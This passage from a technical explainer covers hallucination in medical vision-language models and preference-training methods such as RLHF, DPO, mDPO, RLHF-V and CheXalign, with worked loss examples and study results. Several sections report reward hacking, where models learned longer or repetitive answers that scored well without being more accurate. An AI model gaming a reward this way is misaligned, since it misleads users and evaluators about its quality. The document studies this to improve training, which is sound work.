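To check the erasures, Gurram showed 128 of the images to two trainee physicians, one in internal medicine and one in radiology, each with a year of experience. They weren't told which images had been edited, and they were hardly better than chance at identifying them. But they still reported the finding in 35 of 64 readings of erased images (54.7%). Gurram had set 10% in advance as the limit for calling the erasures clean.

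Some of these reports were probably false alarms. The trainees also reported a finding in 23 of 64 readings of lesion-free images (36%), which suggests that they were quick to see disease. Both trainees reported a finding on 13 of the erased images. For 4 of these, the question was only whether there was an abnormality, so "yes" would have been correct if the image showed a different one. In other cases the software may have removed a tumour but left the swelling around it. The trainees didn't give reasons, so nobody knows how many of the reports each explanation accounts for.

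The trainees failed to report the finding in 45% of readings of erased images and in 9% of readings of images edited elsewhere. By the ESG formula, that is a gap of about 0.36, in the middle of the frontier models' range. The comparison is rough because the trainees saw far fewer images than the models did. Still, doctors often reported a finding after the lesion had been erased, so it would be wrong to treat every such claim by a model as a hallucination.

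The models' answers also support this. The nine frontier models claimed the finding 82% of the time on the 13 erased images where both trainees still reported it, and 26% of the time (95% confidence interval 10% to 42%) on the ten images that both trainees considered clean. A rate of 26% on images without visible disease would still be worrying in a clinic, but it is about half the rate for the full test, and ten images are too few to establish the rate.

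The evidence that erasing an image removed the lesion is strongest in colonoscopy, where a polyp is usually a distinct bump with few signs beyond its edges. The trainees reported a polyp about as often in erased images (3 of 12 readings) as in lesion-free ones (2 of 12). Across all 83 colonoscopy cases with a polyp, the frontier models reported 96% of the polyps in the original images and 45% after Gurram had erased them. This is the study's strongest evidence that the models report lesions they can't see, although the trainees checked only six of the erased images.

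The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Its second version added the trainees' readings. A larger study of 212 images with board-certified radiologists and endoscopists is in progress. If these specialists find the erased chest X-rays and ultrasounds clean, it will be much harder to attribute the high claim rates on those images to the editing.

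## How preference training works

A model can report a polyp that has been erased from the image in the same words it would use for one that is present. Supervised fine-tuning cannot directly discourage such a report because it gives the model only answers to imitate, while preference training also gives it answers to avoid.

### What a comparison adds

Suppose the reference report for an X-ray reads "Small left pleural effusion", and the model gives "left" a probability of 0.5. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for that word is the same whether the other 0.5 goes to "right", which would be a dangerous error, or to "left-sided", which would be fine. Raising the probability of "left" lowers the total probability of the alternatives, but the loss doesn't penalize "right" more than "left-sided".

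*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen et al., 2023) points out another weakness of imitation. The people who write reference answers don't know what the model can make out in an image. For example, a radiologist looking at a full-size X-ray may report a 3 mm nodule that disappears when software shrinks the image for the model. Fine-tuning on that report makes the model more likely to mention nodules it can't detect, so in effect it learns to guess.

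A preference pair identifies the error. If the preferred answer says "left" and the rejected one says "right" for the same image, training lowers the probability of "right" relative to "left". A pair can also favour admitting uncertainty over guessing, while a model that learns by imitating radiologists' reports would rarely see such admissions.

Better reference answers alone may not be enough to reduce hallucination. Sun and colleagues used a model trained on human preferences to filter out 30%, 50% or 70% of a fine-tuning set, then trained on what was left. Results on their hallucination benchmark hardly changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model still had no negative examples to learn from, but also that the filter may have been too weak, so the test is inconclusive.

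### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe its usual three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a model on reference answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same input, and a person chooses the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score.
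3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write y_w for the preferred answer, y_l for the rejected one and r for the score, with image m and question q as before:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(m, q, y_w) − r(m, q, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

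If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that people choose each half the time. If one scores a point higher, it predicts that they choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The third step maximizes

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p is the model in training and p_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the first step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the two models differ. It is the average of ln [p(y | m, q) / p_ref(y | m, q)] over the answers that the model in training generates, and it is zero if the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this difference. Without the penalty, the model could move towards unusual answers on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or keep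 repeating a few high-scoring answers.

Sun and colleagues brought RLHF to vision-language models. They collected 10,000 comparisons for $3,000, asking crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only if there was no difference. The resulting reward model was poor at detecting hallucinations. During training, the vision-language model learned to write longer answers, which scored well but were no more accurate, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

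Standard RLHF with a large reward model raised the score on LLaVA-Bench, which measures general answer quality, from 86.3 to 93.4. The score on MMHal-Bench, a 96-question hallucination test scored from 0 to 6, stayed at 1.8. It rose to 2.1 when Sun and colleagues gave the reward model extra information about each image, such as captions written by people, and penalized wrong choices and long answers. The gain is small, the test is short, and they acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on it.

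### From a reward to a direct loss

RLHF needs a reward model and new answers generated throughout training, so it takes a lot of compute and is sometimes unstable. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same objective leads to a loss that needs neither. They worked with text alone, but the derivation is the same with an image in the input.

It starts from a known result. For any reward r, the model that maximizes the RLHF objective is

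p*(y | m, q) = p_ref(y | m, q) × exp(r(m, q, y) / β) / Z(m, q)

The best model shifts the reference model's probabilities towards answers with higher rewards. Dividing by Z(m, q), the sum of p_ref × exp(r / β) over all possible answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the only possible answers are "left" and "right", with a reference probability of 0.5 each and rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best model would write "left" 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would do so more than 99.9% of the time, because a smaller β means a smaller penalty for drifting from the reference model.

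Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it covers every possible text. But the formula can be turned around to express the reward through the model:

r(m, q, y) = β ln [p*(y | m, q) / p_ref(y | m, q)] + β ln Z(m, q)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same image and question, so the term with Z is the same for both and cancels. Replacing p* with the model in training, p, gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) for one pair:

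DPO loss = −ln σ(β ln [p(y_w | m, q) / p_ref(y_w | m, q)] − β ln [p(y_l | m, q) / p_ref(y_l | m, q)])

- m and q are the image and the question.
- y_w and y_l are the preferred and the rejected answer.
- p(y | m, q) is the probability of the whole answer under the model in training, and p_ref(y | m, q) is its probability under the reference model.
- β sets how strongly a change from the reference model counts. A common value is 0.1.
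- σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The logarithm of p / p_ref is called a log-ratio. It is positive if training has made an answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The difference between the two log-ratios, multiplied by β, is the margin. DPO lowers the loss by increasing the margin. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the reference model in the formula replaces the separate penalty on drift.

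Before training, p and p_ref are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training then raises the preferred answer's log-ratio to +2, making that answer about 7 times as likely as before. It also lowers the rejected answer's log-ratio to −3, making that answer about a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.474.

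The size of each training step also depends on the margin. The gradient formula in Rafailov and colleagues weights each pair by β × σ(−margin). The factor σ(−margin) starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly. In their experiments, training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

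The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. If they are −4 and −9, the margin is again 0.1 × (−4 + 9) = 0.5 and the loss is again 0.474, but the preferred answer is now only about a fiftieth as likely as before. Since the rejected answer has also become less likely, the lost probability must have gone to answers outside the pair. The loss doesn't control which ones. If the pair was about the side of an effusion, the model might now write "No pleural effusion", or "A small effusion on the left", which would do no harm.

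*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as answers that mean the opposite. The paper reports catastrophic cases even when the model was trained on a single prompt with one-token answers.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both preferred and rejected answers became much less likely after DPO, on training and test data. It names similarity between the two answers as an important cause. In "Small left pleural effusion" and "Small right pleural effusion", the word "Small" has the same probability in both answers, so it cancels out of the margin. The model could therefore become less likely to start with "Small" without raising the loss. This is a problem for medicine, where the most informative pairs may differ in just one word.

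Some methods therefore add a term that depends on the preferred answer alone. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, call theirs an anchor:

anchor loss = −ln σ(β ln [p(y_w | m, q) / p_ref(y_w | m, q)] − δ)

They set δ to 0, so the anchor loss is below 0.693 if the preferred answer has become more likely and above 0.693 if it has become less likely. The table adds this term to the worked example.

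| State of the model | Log-ratio of preferred answer | Log-ratio of rejected answer | DPO loss | DPO loss + anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Preferred answer up, rejected answer down | +2 | −3 | 0.474 | 1.072 |
| Both answers down | −4 | −9 | 0.474 | 1.387 |

DPO alone scores the last two states equally. With the anchor, making both answers less likely scores no better than not training. The anchor discourages lowering both probabilities but can't rule it out, because a large enough margin between the two answers could still outweigh the anchor.

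### People correct the errors: RLHF-V

The claim that preference training makes vision-language models trustworthy goes back to Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*. They argued that hallucinations made existing models untrustworthy and so impractical for high-stakes uses, such as guiding visually impaired people or driving. They measured trustworthiness by the hallucination rate, which is much narrower than whether people have good reason to rely on a model for a given use.

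Yu and colleagues had annotators correct the hallucinated parts of an answer and leave the rest alone, rather than choose between two answers. Choosing between two long answers is hard if each has its own mistakes, and the choice doesn't show which words were wrong. In each training pair, the corrected version was the preferred answer and the original was the rejected one. They collected about 1,400 pairs, with an average of 2.65 corrected segments per answer. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

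The loss also gave corrected segments more weight. Standard DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens equally. RLHF-V replaces this sum with

(sum of ln p over unchanged tokens + γ × sum of ln p over corrected tokens) / N

where N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, and γ is 5. If an annotator changes "right" to "left" in "Small right pleural effusion", and each word is one token, N is 3 + 5 = 8. The corrected word then supplies 5/8 of the total weight instead of 1/4.

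Yu and colleagues started from Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. Human annotators checked the answers to 146 questions and image-description tasks for hallucinations of any kind. The models are long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model or training | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Muffin before this training | 74.7% |
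| Muffin fine-tuned on human-written answers (VQAv2) only | 65.1% |
| RLHF-V with standard DPO | 57.5% |
| RLHF-V with extra weight on corrections | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-RLHF (the model of Sun and colleagues) | 72.6% |
| GPT-4V | 45.9% |

The abstract's main figure, a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate, covers only objects. Across all types of hallucination, the rate fell by about 26% (19.2 points), and more than half of the answers still contained a hallucination. Ordinary fine-tuning on human-written answers produced half of that improvement (9.6 points), so imitation can help a good deal when the references are accurate. The corrections accounted for most of the rest. The extra weighting added only 2 points, or about three answers out of 146.

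RLHF-V did better than LLaVA-RLHF with about a seventh as many annotated examples, but the two systems started from different models. Yu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training their own model on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's preference pairs. Training it on just 200 of their own corrections gave a comparable hallucination rate. This supports the idea that a model learns more from seeing where an error lies than from seeing which answer is better overall.

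### A model checks the claims: RLAIF-V

Corrections by people are slow to collect, especially if the people have to be radiologists. Many of the same researchers therefore replaced them with feedback from an open model, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *RLAIF-V*. The method builds its pairs as follows:

1. The model in training writes several answers to the same image and question, each with a different random seed.
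2. A language model splits each answer into single claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20."
3. Software turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, and a vision-language model answers it while looking at the image.
4. The number of claims for which "no" is more probable than "yes" becomes the answer's error count. In each pair, the answer with fewer errors is the preferred one.

The model then trains on these pairs with DPO, writes new answers and starts again, for four rounds of about 4,000 instructions each.

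Splitting the answers into claims was essential, because people agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs when the checking model rated single claims but only 66.7% when it rated whole answers. Checking one claim against a picture is evidently much easier than grading a whole description, which may also be why a model can learn from its own checks. For OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model that checked its own answers, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 52.7% to 35.6% on the 146 items that the RLHF-V study used. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had a larger model as its checker, it fell from 67.1% to 44.5%.

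A checker can't correct errors that it shares with the model being trained. For example, if neither can tell which side an effusion is on, the checker can't identify the reports that name the wrong side.

A more basic weakness of the scoring rule is that it counts false claims but gives no credit for true ones. An answer with two claims, both true, beats an answer with six true claims and one false claim. Yu and colleagues kept the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers within one word of each other, but a long answer can still make few claims. This weakness may help explain why, in Lee's comparison of captions, the RLAIF-V model wrote slightly longer text but named fewer objects.

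### Pairs the model could have written itself

RLAIF-V takes both answers in a pair from the model being trained, and this greatly reduced hallucination in one test. Yu and colleagues used the instructions from the RLHF-V data to train LLaVA-1.5-7B on different kinds of pairs. The model hallucinated an object in 28.5% of its image descriptions after training on the original pairs, in which people had corrected other models' answers, and in 10.1% after training on pairs of its own answers. When the researchers replaced the preferred answers in the model's own pairs with the human-corrected ones, the rate rose to 25.7%, although the corrected answers were of higher quality.

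In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a small minimum probability, and off-policy otherwise. They explain that DPO inherits the RLHF objective, which penalizes the model for giving probability to answers that the reference model would almost never write.

Training can stall on such an answer. A 100-token report with a total loss of 50, like the one considered earlier, has a probability of about 10⁻²². Suppose a radiologist's version of the same report has a probability of only 10⁻⁶⁰ because its style is so unlike the model's. Training then makes it 10²⁰ times as likely, while the rejected answer's probability stays the same. The log-ratio is now 46 and the margin 4.6, so the pair's weight factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01. The pair now has little effect on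 DPO training, even though the radiologist's version is still 10¹⁸ times less likely than a typical report by the model.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can never learn strictly off-policy answers through standard DPO. That is true only in the limit of zero probability, and a language model gives every text some probability, however small. But the problem is real in practice, since standard DPO left the average probability of 200 heavily revised answers almost unchanged in their tests.

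They divide earlier methods by the source of the pairs:

| Source of the pairs | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inserts errors into a correct answer | POVID | The model may never make these errors itself |
| A person or another model corrects the model's answer | RLHF-V | The corrected text may be off-policy |
| The model writes both answers | RLAIF-V | Both answers may contain the same hallucination |

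One method combines expert correction with on-policy data. GPT-4V makes minimal corrections to the model's answers. The model is fine-tuned on the corrected answers and on reference answers, which makes both more likely. DPO then begins, with the fine-tuned model as the new reference model.

Yang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 4,800 examples and tested it on AMBER, which has 1,004 images. The share of answers with a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 22.6% with preference training alone, to 23.2% with the fine-tuning step alone and to 11.6% with both. Adding the fine-tuning step to preference training barely changed the share of objects in the images that the model mentioned (from 48.0% to 47.9%), so the further drop in hallucinations did not come from saying less. The original model mentioned 51.6% of the objects, however, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model had become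 more conservative.

For medicine, this suggests that a radiologist's report can be a poor preferred answer even if it's correct. A lightly corrected version of the model's own draft would probably teach the model more.

### Preferences between images

Even on-policy pairs can fail to teach a model to use the image. Suppose that every rejected answer in a data set contains "unchanged since the prior study" and no preferred answer does. The model can learn to favor the preferred answers by avoiding that phrase, without using the X-rays. Pairs that differ only in "left" versus "right" require the image, provided that each side is correct equally often.

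Wang and colleagues tested how much a model learns from images during standard DPO by removing all the images from 10,000 preference pairs. They trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, once with the images and once without. The version trained without images did about as well on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better, so the model had evidently learned little from the images. The test used one small model and one set of pairs, and better pairs might have given a different result.

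Their method, mDPO, adds pairs in which only the image differs. The preferred answer y_w stays the same, but the model sees it once with the intact image m and once with a damaged image m′:

image loss = −ln σ(β ln [p(y_w | m, q) / p_ref(y_w | m, q)] − β ln [p(y_w | m′, q) / p_ref(y_w | m′, q)])

If training makes an answer seven times as likely with either image, both log-ratios rise by about 2, the margin stays at 0 and the image loss stays at 0.693. The image loss falls only if the log-ratio becomes higher with the intact image than with the damaged one. Making certain phrases more likely regardless of the image therefore doesn't reduce it. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO loss, the image loss and the anchor loss.

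Wang and colleagues got the best results when the damaged image was a random crop of less than 20% of the original. An unrelated image worked less well, probably because it is too easy to recognise as wrong. This fits with RLHF-V's finding that cropping training images without changing their captions increased hallucinations. A crop can remove an object that the text mentions, so the cropped image should be the rejected one.

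The table shows how Bunny did with and without each added term.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) | Image descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% |
| DPO + anchor loss | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| DPO + image loss | 2.50 | 34.3% |
| DPO + both (mDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0% |

The image loss helped more than the anchor, and the two together helped most. The score rose most on questions with a false premise, from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO, although MMHal-Bench has only about a dozen such questions. The score for describing attributes such as colour fell slightly, and the model mentioned fewer of the objects in the images.

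Yang and colleagues also used an image loss, with 30% of the pixels masked. Without this loss, their 7-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate on AMBER rose from 11.6% to 15.4%, and the share of its answers that got stuck repeating a phrase rose from 0.6% to 15.7%. So a second group, damaging the images in a different way, also found support for the idea.

An image loss makes the answer depend on the image, but not necessarily on the right part of it. A model could lower the loss by recognising that an image is cropped or masked and becoming less willing to make any claim about it. That would not help it find a small effusion on an intact X-ray. Training on a counterfactual pair of images that differ only in the effusion would push the model more strongly to look for the effusion itself.

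### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and hallucinations can start there too. A model that wrongly writes "There is blunting on the right" in its reasoning will probably put the effusion on the right in its answer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated more than the original model on AMBER. The reasoning models also gave less weight to image tokens in their internal calculations.

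Most answers contained hallucinations when the reasoning did, and almost none did otherwise. Fang and colleagues treat this as a causal link, which is plausible because the reasoning is part of the model's input when it generates the answer. But an easy image would also lead to both sound reasoning and a correct answer, so the pattern doesn't prove that correcting the reasoning would correct the answer.

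The C3PO method first fine-tunes the model on its own reasoning, after a program has removed the 10% of tokens that carry the least information. It then applies preference training to the reasoning itself. A stronger model, Qwen3-VL, is given the image, the question and the reference answer, and corrects the reasoning sentence by sentence to produce the preferred chain. Each input also has three rejected chains: the model's original, one written with part of the image randomly masked, and one written under an instruction to rely more on general expectations than on the image.

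Write z_w for the corrected chain and z_l for a rejected one. The loss for each such pair is

chain loss = −ln σ(β ln [p(z_w | m, q) / p_ref(z_w | m, q)] − β ln [p(z_l | m, q) / p_ref(z_l | m, q)])

A second DPO loss compares reasoning chains together with their answers, because better reasoning alone doesn't guarantee a better or properly formatted answer. An anchor keeps the preferred texts from becoming less likely.

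Unlike mDPO, C3PO uses the masked image only to produce a rejected chain. The loss then compares both chains given the intact image. Because the rejected chain is what the model writes when visual information is missing, its errors are more realistic than ones inserted by hand. But the chains may also differ in wording, so the model could learn to tell them apart by style without using the image.

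Fang and colleagues trained five reasoning models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and report fewer hallucinations in all of them. They took their training examples from the everyday photographs and questions in the RLAIF-V data, where a general model such as Qwen3-VL can recognise most errors. Correcting reasoning about a faint shadow on an X-ray would require a checker that can read X-rays.

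## Preference training for medical images and reports

A general vision-language model can check whether a photograph shows a clock, but it is much worse at judging a faint shadow at the base of a lung. Anyone who builds medical preference pairs therefore has to choose whether a radiologist, an existing report, a scoring program or another model will determine which answer is better. They also have to choose what differs within a pair, which can be a whole report, a single word such as "left", or the part of the image that shows the lesion. These two choices largely determine which errors the training can correct.

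### Removing references to earlier examinations

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to apply DPO to medical vision-language models. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, they had the narrow aim of stopping a model from comparing an X-ray with earlier exams it had never received.

They took about 20,000 MIMIC-CXR reports containing the letters "compar", as in "comparison". GPT-4 then sorted the lines of each report into three groups and edited them:

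- Lines without a comparison stayed as they were.
- Lines that were partly a comparison got a new wording. "Consolidation has worsened", for example, became "Consolidation is present".
- Lines that contained nothing but a comparison, such as "Cardiac size is unchanged", disappeared.

The edited report was the preferred answer and the radiologist's original was the rejected one. In the invented case, "Small left pleural effusion" would be preferred over "Small left pleural effusion, unchanged since the prior study". Both answers name the correct side, so this pair would teach the model nothing about left and right.

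Standard DPO counts every token of the rejected report, although most of its lines are correct. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also tried two versions, one that gave half weight to the lines shared by both reports and one that gave them no weight. They tested the resulting models on 1,383 examinations. RadCliQ in the table is a score designed to reflect radiologists' opinions of a report, and lower is better.

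| Training | Lines citing an earlier exam, per report | Reports citing one | RadCliQ (edited references) | Reports with a major error (expert check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 51.6% | 1.38 | 64% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 1.00 | 61% |
| DPO, all lines count equally | 0.42 | 27.4% | 1.28 | 64% |
| DPO, shared lines count half | 0.28 | 20.9% | 1.36 | 85% |
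| DPO, shared lines do not count | 0.39 | 25.2% | 1.32 | 70% |

DPO reduced the number of lines that cite an earlier exam by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, as measured by a search for 43 word fragments such as "unchanged" and "prior". A radiologist or radiology resident also read each model's reports on 33 of the examinations and counted a smaller reduction, from 0.97 lines per report to between 0.52 and 0.30, or a factor of 1.9 to 3.2.

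RadCliQ scores stayed about the same or improved slightly after DPO. But the version that cited the fewest earlier exams made a major error in 28 of the 33 reports, compared with 21 for the original model. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to choose a model only by how many comparisons it invents. None of the DPO versions had fewer major errors than the original model, so a radiologist would still have had to correct most of the reports.

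Supervised fine-tuning did best on RadCliQ but hardly reduced the number of invented comparisons with earlier exams. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data are not enough without the DPO loss. This conclusion is less certain than it looks, because GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references to earlier exams. The edited reports still had about 1.2 such lines each, and the fine-tuned model wrote 1.3, so it may have been imitating the edited reports. Fine-tuning on cleaner reports might have worked better. DPO can work despite incomplete editing because it learns from the difference between the original and edited reports.

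Preference training is unusually well suited to reducing invented comparisons with earlier exams because the error is visible in the text alone. GPT-4 can find the word "unchanged" without seeing the X-ray, and the model can learn to avoid it without getting better at reading X-rays. A model that never receives earlier exams can drop such phrases for every image without losing a true finding, whereas a model that stopped writing "fracture" would miss real fractures.

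Even this correction can leave a gap in the report when it deletes a whole line. Without "Cardiac size is unchanged", the report may contain nothing about the heart, and the model would have to read the image to replace the line with "The heart is enlarged". If a hospital supplies earlier X-rays, the model would also need different training, because comparisons would then be useful.

### Ranking reports without radiologists

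The text alone doesn't reveal whether an effusion is on the left or the right. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) check such claims against reports that radiologists have already written. They consider new feedback from radiologists the gold standard but too expensive to collect on a large scale. For one model, they started from 80,000 examinations. If each comparison took two minutes, a radiologist would need about 2,700 hours to rank one pair of reports per examination.

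Their method builds pairs automatically:

1. The model writes four reports on the same examination.
2. A scoring program compares each one with the radiologist's report.
3. The report with the highest score becomes the preferred answer and the one with the lowest score becomes the rejected answer. If all four scores are equal, the examination drops out.

The model wrote both answers itself, so they are on-policy. Hein and colleagues tried two scoring programs. GREEN counts matching findings and clinically significant errors, while BERTScore is a general measure of text similarity.

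Training on preferences based on GREEN scores made some models very wordy. With the settings that gave the best GREEN score, DPO lengthened the reports of CheXagent, the older of the two models, from an average of 56 words to 140, while the radiologists' reports averaged 58. The preferred reports in the training pairs were only 7% longer than the rejected ones, so DPO greatly amplified a small difference.

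Most of the extra text was repetition, and GREEN's formula suggests why that could pay. A draft with one matching finding and one significant error scores 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50. If the scoring model counts a repetition of the correct finding as a second match, the score rises to 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67, although the report contains nothing new. Hein and colleagues responded with a length-controlled score:

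LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(length of draft / length of reference, 1)

A draft twice as long as the reference loses half its score, and a short draft gets no bonus. With training settings chosen by this score instead, CheXagent's reports averaged 69 words after DPO. The average for the newer model, CheXagent-2, rose from 47 words to 55. Its reports had been shorter than the radiologists', so some of the added text may describe findings it used to leave out.

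A higher GREEN score proves little when the model was trained on preferences chosen with GREEN, so Hein and colleagues relied on CheXbert, a program that labels reports for 14 categories, such as pleural effusion and pneumonia. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, and the averages combine several methods of averaging over the categories.

| Model and finding | Before | DPO with GREEN's pairs | DPO with BERTScore's pairs |
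|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, average | 47.9 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| CheXagent-2, average | 55.1 | 56.4 | 55.0 |
| CheXagent-2, pleural effusion | 72.0 | 73.8 | 74.9 |
| CheXagent-2, pneumothorax | 52.7 | 52.6 | 55.0 |
| CheXagent-2, fracture | 33.0 | 25.5 | 27.1 |
| CheXagent-2, pneumonia | 28.4 | 32.5 | 6.6 |

For CheXagent, BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity, produced better preference pairs than GREEN, which was made for radiology. Hein and colleagues suspect that GREEN was easier to exploit. For CheXagent-2, the average F1 score changed little, but the scores for some findings changed a lot. The score for pneumonia collapsed with BERTScore's pairs, and the score for fractures fell with both kinds of pair. F1 doesn't show whether the model now reported pneumonia too rarely or too often, which a hospital would need to know before using it.

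The gains in report writing didn't carry over to six other tasks, such as identifying the disease in an X-ray. CheXagent-2's average accuracy on them was 82.2% both before and after training. Hein and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen, so the model may have learned to write better reports from much the same visual information.

### Another patient's report as the rejected answer

*RRG-DPO* (Liu, Wei and colleagues) also starts from existing reports, but the rejected answer is a real report on a different patient. The preferred answer is the radiologist's report on the X-ray in question.

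In their test, picking the other report at random lowered the F1 score of EKAGen, one of their models, from 0.380 to 0.359 and worsened all eight other measures. They suspect that a random report is too easy to tell from the right one. Random pairs may still work in other set-ups, since *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) reports gains of up to 5% on clinical measures without additional labels, rewards or preference annotations.

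RRG-DPO makes the choice between the preferred and rejected reports harder. It finds the 20 reports closest in meaning to the preferred one, then uses CheXbert to select the one whose findings differ most as the rejected report. If the preferred report is "Small left pleural effusion. The heart is of normal size", the rejected one might be "Small left pleural effusion. The heart is enlarged."

The first sentence of this rejected report is true, and standard DPO could make it less likely along with the false one. Liu and colleagues therefore delete the conflicting sentences and protect what remains. Write y_s for the shortened report and y_w for the preferred one, as before. The loss for a pair is

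loss = −ln σ(margin − λ × fall(y_w) − γ × fall(y_s))

The margin is the same as in DPO. The term fall(y) measures how far training has lowered ln p(y | m, q) below its value under the reference model, and it is 0 if the value hasn't fallen. Liu and colleagues set λ to 1 and γ to 0.1. Like the anchor in mDPO, the λ term is meant to keep the preferred answer from becoming less likely.

After this training, EKAGen mentioned more of the findings in the reference reports, with recall rising from 36.7% to 48.7%. Precision, the share of its claimed findings that were also in the reference, barely changed (from 45.6% to 46.2%). For CT2Rep, a model for chest CT scans, recall rose from 7.3% to 23.2% and precision from 20.6% to 27.5%. Both models therefore claimed more findings than before, whereas the preference-trained caption models in Lee's comparison named fewer objects. PromptMRG, which started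 with the best scores, gained very little.

CheXbert both selected the rejected reports and produced these scores, so the models may have learned in part to score well on CheXbert. RadGraph is a separate measure that compares the medical terms in two reports and the relations between those terms. EKAGen's RadGraph score rose only from 0.201 to 0.207, a much smaller gain than in recall.

### Errors that the scoring programs miss

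CheXbert's 14 categories don't distinguish left from right. Suppose a patient has a left pleural effusion, and the most suitable report from another patient reads "Small right pleural effusion. The heart is enlarged." CheXbert gives left and right effusions the same label, so the first sentence doesn't count as a conflict and stays in the shortened report. RRG-DPO's loss would then penalize the model for making that sentence less likely, even though naming the wrong side is the most dangerous error for a patient who needs a drain.

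GREEN checks the location of a finding, but it does not penalise an unsupported comparison if the radiologist made one too. In an example from Hein and colleagues, CheXagent-2 described the outline of the heart as "stable" before training and "enlarged but stable" afterwards, although it had no earlier X-ray to compare with. Their scoring programs had left such phrases in, and they noticed them because a radiologist colour-coded 18 reports on three examinations.

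Ranking can also reward guesses. If a radiologist reported a nodule too small for the model to detect, a draft that happens to mention one will score higher than three drafts that don't. Some of these rewards cancel out over many pairs. If the encoder produces the same features for left and right effusions, "left" should win about as many pairs as "right". But rewards for statements that are usually true don't cancel out. A model that always writes "The bones are intact" will match most references without using the image.

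A radiologist looking at the image could catch these errors, but none of these three groups trained on radiologists' choices between reports. Radiologists helped Banerjee and colleagues only to compile the list of telltale words and check the results. *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization* (2024) instead addresses differences in what radiologists want from a report. Its model takes a weight for each of several rewards. This could help a hospital choose between styles of report, but one of the rewards would still have to measure whether the findings are right.

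Expert preferences may take less time to collect than the figure of 2,700 hours suggests. RLHF-V needed only about 1,400 corrected answers, which at ten minutes each would take about 230 hours. Hospitals where radiologists edit AI drafts also produce preference pairs as a by-product, with the draft as the rejected answer and the signed report as the preferred one. However, any invented fracture the radiologist overlooked would remain in the preferred answer, and style changes would be mixed in with the corrections.

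### False answers, noise on the lesion and weights

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *MMedPO*, use pairs of answers as well as pairs of images, and they give more weight to pairs that matter clinically. Their main experiments train LLaVA-Med in four steps:

1. The model answers each question several times. GPT-4o selects the answer that conflicts most clearly with the reference, or writes a plausible false answer if none of them is wrong enough. The reference is the preferred answer.
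2. A program called MedKLIP marks the region of the image that probably shows disease, and Zhu and colleagues add noise there. The model should now find the reference answer more likely with the intact image than with the noisy one. This is the idea behind mDPO's image loss, but the damage is limited to the lesion.
3. Several medical language models rate how clinically relevant each false answer is, without seeing the image. Each one accepts the previous model's score or proposes another, until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. For a noisy image, the weight depends on how confident MedKLIP is about the region.
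4. The model trains on both kinds of pair. The loss for each is the DPO loss multiplied by the weight, after scaling.

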